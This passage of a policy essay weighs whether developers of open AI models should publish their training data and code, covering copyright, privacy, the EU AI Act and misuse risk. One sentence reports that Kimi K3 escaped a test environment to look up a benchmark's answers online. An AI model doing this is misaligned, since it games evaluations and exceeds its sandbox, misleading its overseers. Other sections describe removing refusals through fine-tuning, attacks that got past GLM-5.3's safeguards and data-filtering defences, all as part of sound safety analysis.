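"Much of it" is harder to interpret. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) describes Nemotron as a set of models, datasets and recipes. A third-party copy of one of the models, Unsloth AI's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, has tags that link to NVIDIA's pretraining and post-training collections. People could study those collections or train a new model on them, but failing to find a particular document there would not show that NVIDIA never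 used it.

Ai2 publishes the most complete releases. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announces five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with their training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Ai2 meant the models as a successor to EleutherAI's Pythia, whose largest model does little better than chance on a common test of knowledge. The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. A university laboratory might be able to afford that, but few laboratories could afford to rerun Olmo 3.

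### The gap in capability

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, published a new version of its index on 27 October. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, and the best models with released weights scored 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Moonshot released them eight days later, which narrowed the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the best model with released weights from 26 points to 12.

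In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days instead. He found the first publicly available closed model to match each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Neither source scores a fully open model, so the distance between fully open and open-weight models has to be estimated. When Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it wrote that the 32-billion-weight reasoning model had narrowed the gap to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size that Alibaba had released in April 2025. Olmo 3 was therefore still a little weaker than a model seven months older. Olmo 3.1 improved on it in December. Unless another fully open model has since done much better,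 the best fully open models are probably around a year and a half behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Most of this gap seems to come from money. Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 90 times as many weights as Olmo 3.1, and the Olmo 3 team reported using about a sixth as many training tokens as Qwen 3. Fully open models do well against models trained with similar compute. Ai2 compared Olmicro with other base models whose training compute it could estimate, and only Falcon-H1 scored higher with a similar amount. The comparison used Ai2's own set of benchmarks and covered only small models, but it provides no evidence that publishing the data makes a model worse.

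### Copying a work and republishing it

A model developer rarely owns the training data, unlike someone who writes a grammar and usually owns what they wrote. Applying the GPL to a folder of other people's web pages would not give the developer ownership of them.

Copyright includes separate rights over copying a work and making it available to the public, for instance by posting it on a website. Training requires copies, because the developer has to download and process the text, but it doesn't require showing the text to anyone else.

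The European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, in a 2019 directive, allow people to copy works but not to make them available to others. Article 4 lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Article 3 gives research organisations a similar permission that owners can't opt out of.

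Suppose a gardener posts advice on her blog, reserves all her rights and says nothing about data mining. A developer in Germany may download the blog and train a model on it. If the developer then uploads its training data to Hugging Face, it publishes her blog without permission. The law treats the two acts differently because nobody reads the copy on the developer's server, so it doesn't compete with the original, while anybody could read the copy in a public dataset. A competing copy matters little for a free blog but a great deal for a novel.

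A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum used this to argue against requiring open source developers to publish their data, because such a rule would bar them from relying on the mining exceptions, which developers of closed models could still use. The contributor added that a developer who copies a work must follow the law of the country where the copying happens, but one who posts a dataset online must follow the law of every country where people can open it. These differences affect even old or official works. Documents by US government employees are in the public domain in the United States but not in every other country, and the first Mickey Mouse film is still protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty.

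The argument is sound for Europe, but laws elsewhere vary. Japan's exception covers any use needed for analysis unless it unreasonably harms the owner, which may allow developers to share datasets. Singapore lets people share copies made for analysis, but only to verify the results or collaborate on the research. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case.

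Copyright also hasn't stopped everyone from releasing data. Ai2 publishes trillions of tokens of web text, and Common Crawl has distributed copies of web pages for years. Ai2's licence for its pretraining collection covers only the institute's own rights in the collection, not the rights in each page, so people who redistribute it take on some of the same risk. Both American non-profits have evidently judged that risk acceptable, but a company with billions in revenue would be a more attractive target for a lawsuit.

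### Privacy, lawsuits, competition and hosting

Developers have a strong reason to withhold text that contains personal data. Chatbot conversations can include medical questions or details about other people, and users never agreed to publish them. Web pages are already public, but a dataset can preserve a page that its author has deleted. If someone asks a developer to erase their address, the developer can remove it from its own copy of the dataset but not from copies others have downloaded.

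A model can memorise personal details such as an address, so releasing its weights also poses a privacy risk, though a smaller one than releasing the training data. The Apertus team tried to remove personal data before training, and tells users to apply an output filter that the team updates as deletion requests come in. A developer that considers its data too private to publish should also check what its model can repeat. Privacy doesn't explain why a developer would withhold its training code or a collection of mathematics problems.

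Developers also keep data back because they fear lawsuits. This reason is separate from copyright, because secrecy can protect a developer whether or not it broke the law. The Pile, EleutherAI's text collection, included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Because the data was public, a journalist could build a search tool, and authors found their own books in it. Keeping a dataset secret prevents such searches, though a court can still order a company to disclose what it used. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, although the judge had ruled that training on books was itself fair use.

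Legal risk is a real reason to keep data back, but it deserves less sympathy than the others. Developers lower that risk by saying nothing, whether their data is lawful or pirated, and outsiders can't tell which it is.

Post-training data is the best place to test whether developers withhold data because of competition, since the copyright argument is weaker there. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, with its own systems for running the tasks and checking their quality. A company can build many such tasks without copying copyrighted work. Ai2 has published some of its own. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments that researchers "fully own", and links to the model, code and data. If Moonshot withholds comparable material, the most likely reason is that competitors would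 use it.

Moonshot needs income from its models. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports that the company shared technical details of Kimi K3 but requires large-scale users to buy a commercial licence. Open models are generally hard to sell. They account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

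The four developers in the table that publish most of their recipes have other sources of money. Ai2 is a non-profit, Swiss public institutions built Apertus, and Marin began at a university. NVIDIA sells chips for training, so it gains when more people train models. This suggests that competition explains more of the secrecy than copyright does, since all four face much the same copyright problem as Moonshot.

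The competitive reason also weakens the claim that weights are the whole source. Sam Hartman of Debian wrote on the Open Source Initiative's forum that Debian sometimes asks whether the original author has an advantage over everyone else because of the form the author keeps. If so, Debian may not have all the source. A developer that withholds data to stay ahead implies that it has such an advantage. But the advantage may be only in building the next model, which is one of the changes for which people prefer the data anyway.

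The cost of hosting is the weakest reason for keeping the data back. At about four bytes a token, the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 come to 22 terabytes, roughly eight times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Storing that much costs around $500 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Downloads cost more, perhaps $2,000 for each full copy, but Hugging Face hosts many public datasets without charging the publisher. Either sum is tiny compared with the $2.75 million it cost to train Olmo 3. Video takes up much more space than text, so a developer of video models would have a better case for citing hosting costs.

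### Partial remedies

Developers can avoid the copyright problem by training only on text that anyone may republish. Kandpal and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, including public-domain books, government documents and openly licensed code. The two models they trained on it, each with 7 billion weights, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that size.

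That is a good result, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and eight terabytes is only about two trillion tokens before filtering, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. The licences can also be wrong, because people sometimes upload other people's work under an open licence they had no right to grant. The forum contributor who raised the Mickey Mouse example warned that no reliable register of copyright status exists, so a developer can't look each work up.

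A developer can also publish a list of web addresses and the code that processed the pages. The recipient then copies the pages under whatever copyright exception applies in their country. The contributor gave the example of a set of web pages with a version history. If the developer states which version it used, when and how it retrieved the pages, and how it split the text into tokens, another person could rebuild the dataset exactly without either of them republishing a page.

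Few pages keep such a history, so it is better to point to records in a dated archive such as Common Crawl than to the live web. The Apertus scripts partly do this. The developer could also add a fingerprint of each document, a short number computed from its text, so that recipients could confirm they had the right version.

Developers who release links instead of images can still give people access to illegal material. LAION, the non-profit behind OpenCLIP, released LAION-5B, a dataset of links to more than five billion images, with their captions. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that the links led to over a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the following August. The researcher could find the images only because the list was public, and developers with secret collections of web images had probably gathered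 some of the same files.

For data that nobody may publish, a developer can offer supervised access. HathiTrust, which holds scanned books from research libraries, lets researchers run programs on books still in copyright without taking a copy of the text. A model developer could do the same, or provide a search box that returns the number of matching documents. This would help a novelist find out whether her book is in the data. It wouldn't help someone who wants to remove the book and retrain, unless the developer also let that person train a model on its machines, and the developer would still decide who gets access.

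A partial release can still be useful. Hartman imagined fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a model whose training data is secret, to help guide discussions in the open source community. He would publish his own examples and code, with pointers to any examples he couldn't share. Other people could then apply his part of the recipe to a base model they liked better. Moonshot could likewise publish what it used to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro without publishing anything about K3's pretraining. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data, and such a release would let outsiders examine that claim, at least for post-training.

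### What obliges a developer to publish the recipe

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 don't require developers to release training data or code. OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models, can cover data and code as well as weights, but it doesn't require a release to include them. NVIDIA uses it for its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) points out that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence, but that this doesn't mean they meet the OSI's definition of open source AI. Even under the GPL, a developer could withhold the recipe for a model it owned outright.

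The European Union's AI Act does require some disclosure. Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties, and exempts open source models from two of them:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open source model | Open source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
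| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The list doesn't include training data or training code. For this purpose, the Act's idea of an open source model is close to Red Hat's and much looser than the Open Source Initiative's.

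The licence condition excludes some open-weight models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't count if it limits use to research, sets a threshold on the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Kimi K3 would probably fail because large-scale users need a commercial licence. A qualifying provider also can't charge for the model.

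The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Pretraining Olmo 3's largest model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ by the formula *C* = 6*ND*, roughly a tenth of that threshold. The largest Olmicro took about 8.5 × 10²², which is below the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose. The developer of a small, fully open model may therefore have no obligations under Article 53, even though it publishes far more than the Act requires of any developer.

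Only one of the four duties, the training summary, requires developers to tell the public about the data. Open source developers have to provide it too because, according to the Act's recitals, releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about what it was trained on. Under the Commission's template, developers name the main public datasets and describe licensed, user and synthetic data in general terms. For scraped text, they list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

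A summary like this could reveal that a developer scraped a large pirate library. The gardener couldn't use it to find out whether her blog was in the data, because a single blog is unlikely to be among the largest sources. Nobody could rebuild the dataset from it either, since a domain name doesn't identify the pages, the dates or the filters. Under the recitals, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. It contains much less than the data information required by the Open Source AI Definition, which must be enough for a skilled person to build a similar system.

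These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released earlier. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Article 53 duties are separate, so developers of general-purpose models get no extra time to publish their summaries.

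## Does publishing the recipe change the risk of misuse?

The GPL defines source code as the form preferred for editing, regardless of whether releasing it could cause harm. This hardly matters for a calculator, but a language model can help someone break into computers or learn about dangerous viruses, so its developer also has to think about misuse.

Bengio and colleagues describe how an open-weight release can be judged by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk from models and other technologies people already have. A recipe can be judged the same way, by asking what someone could do with it that they couldn't do with the weights alone.

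### What public weights already allow

A developer can't take weights back once people have downloaded them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find the files elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can fix it for everybody at once, screen requests and close accounts.

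Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can weaken these refusals. *Beyond the Binary* notes that this can happen by accident when people fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss it. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. The same paper mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited.

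A recent example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. None of these attacks required Zhipu's training data. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also singled out GLM-5.3 among open-weight models for its hacking ability.

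### Knowledge, and training without safeguards

One worry is that recipes teach more people to build capable models. How much a recipe teaches depends on how advanced it is. Someone who wanted to misuse a strong model would do better to download Kimi K3.1 Pro than to spend $2.75 million repeating Olmo 3, which is much weaker. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few groups could afford to follow a recipe for one.

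The few companies and governments able to use a training recipe already have detailed published material. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3's weights came with a technical report, fast code for the attention mechanism and tools for running AI agents at scale. A complete recipe for the strongest model would still be new information, and some of those able to use it would care little about safety. The added risk therefore seems small for Olmo but could be considerable for a model at the frontier. This is a judgement, since Bengio and colleagues list benefits of sharing data and code but don't estimate the added risk.

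Another worry is that a well-funded group could use the recipe to train the model from scratch without its safeguards. If the safeguard is that the model was trained to refuse harmful requests, retraining would waste money, because further training of the released weights can weaken those refusals far more cheaply. Retraining makes sense only if the developer kept hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learned it.

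### The Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this kind of filtering works. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They left one model's data unfiltered and removed text related to biological threats from the data for the others.

The strict version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used for the last 50 billion tokens, ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and kept some of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

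The researchers measured the results with harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology. Such tests are easy to game, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on subjects other than biology held steady.

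The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The protection lasted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards they compared it with. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguards.

There were also clear limits:

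- A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody supplies, for instance through a search tool. A post-training safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences held up against further training and supplied information together.
- Filtering seems to work for precise facts, which appear in few documents. It doesn't reliably prevent general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests.
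- The models were small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size.

O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 300 million tokens is not much, because anyone who can train for 100 steps can probably train for thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The biology text they used belongs to a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

If filtering worked perfectly, the recipe would be more useful to an attacker, because retraining without the filter might be the only way to get the hazardous knowledge into the model. At present, retraining one of these models would be a poor choice, because it takes about 1,800 times as many tokens as the longest attack in the experiments. The attacker would also have to find the hazardous text, which a recipe with filtered data doesn't contain.

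### Publishing the filter

The filter is a more sensitive part of the recipe because its rules show what the developer considered dangerous. Someone could use them to find hazardous documents in web text. Those documents are already public, but the filter would make them faster to find, and O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be what attackers lack. A crude filter would help attackers little because much of what it rejects is ordinary science, but a precise one would help them more.

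O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data "in an abundance of caution". Withholding the dataset makes it harder to obtain, but not impossible, because the filtering code is public.

A developer could withhold the documents its hazard filter rejected and still publish a complete recipe, because those documents were not used to train the model. But if it kept the filter secret, it would probably not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires the complete code for processing the data.

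### Repairing a model through its data

A published recipe also lets people other than the developer make a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues could run their experiments because the text collection they filtered was public. With only a finished model's weights, they would have had to rely on unlearning, which often leaves the information in place.

Training one of their models takes about 16,000 hours on a single H100, according to the formula *C* = 6*ND*, and costs roughly $32,000 at the Olmo team's price of about $2 an hour. A university could afford that, but it could not afford to make the same repair to a frontier model. Outsiders are therefore more likely to use small models to work out what should be removed, and leave it to large developers to apply the results.

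Such work matters because the effects of training data are hard to predict. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick, possibly because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. Their own attempt to train models on false biology mostly failed and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics. Researchers could not have learned either of these findings from a single set of finished weights.

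### Hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model. It found that K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot AI traced the rise to security material in its general training text and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights it removed both, keeping ordinary coding tasks, and measured the effect on an in-house test. The tasks involved recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. Constantin gives these scores, all from Moonshot:

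| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and a model that solves four in five of these tasks is still a capable hacking tool. The removal probably had little effect because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot AI wanted to keep, whereas an obscure fact about a virus appears in few documents and is easier to filter out. Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by further training K3, so filtering the new data could not remove what K3 had already learned.

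Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This argument about marginal risk overlooks the fact that companies can screen requests to their closed models. The comparison with V4.1-Flash is a better defence, because that model is also open and scored higher. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one look harmless. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

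### Full release, staged access or closed weights

People who favour full release, such as the Free Software Foundation, mostly care about who controls AI. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, object that closed commercial development can lack participation, accountability and transparency. They also argue, correctly, that companies can't guarantee safety by testing, since nobody can try every input. The auditing experiments give some evidence that training data helps outside investigators, but this supports giving the recipe to investigators more than giving it to everyone.

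Others defend open models without asking for the recipe. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Moonshot says they also help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

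*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, with developers moving a model to a more open tier only after showing that the risks are manageable. It focuses on weights because people need them to repurpose a model. Staged release, a related approach, gives a model to progressively larger groups. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could write sophisticated attacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is good evidence that a head start helps defenders, though GLM-5.3 had similar abilities within five months.

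Zhipu also released GLM-5.3 in stages. In August, only trusted partners received it, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Times Now's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These systems can protect the copy on Zhipu's servers, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

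A short delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights may not reveal much about the model. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. British and American government institutes tested K3 jointly for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and The Decoder reports that its hacking ability lagged far behind the frontier. In August, after the weights were out, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

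The most restrictive position is that developers should never publish the strongest weights. Anthropic keeps its own models closed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued against Huang in favor of caution. Both men have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells the chips that open ones run on. The best evidence for this position is that people can easily remove safeguards from public weights. Someone could still steal private weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

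Some supporters of open models are reconsidering. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open Olmo models, recorded a podcast with Florian Brand two days after K3.1 Pro's launch. One question in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) is whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity. That question is about weights, on which there is now a good deal of evidence.

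There is much less evidence about recipes. Researchers could give two teams the same open-weight model, give only one team the recipe, and compare their results on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as O'Brien and colleagues' biology questions. Without such an experiment, the safety case for withholding a recipe rests on reasoning, which is fairly persuasive for a precise hazard filter or a frontier developer's newest methods but weak for the web text and training code behind a model like Olmo.
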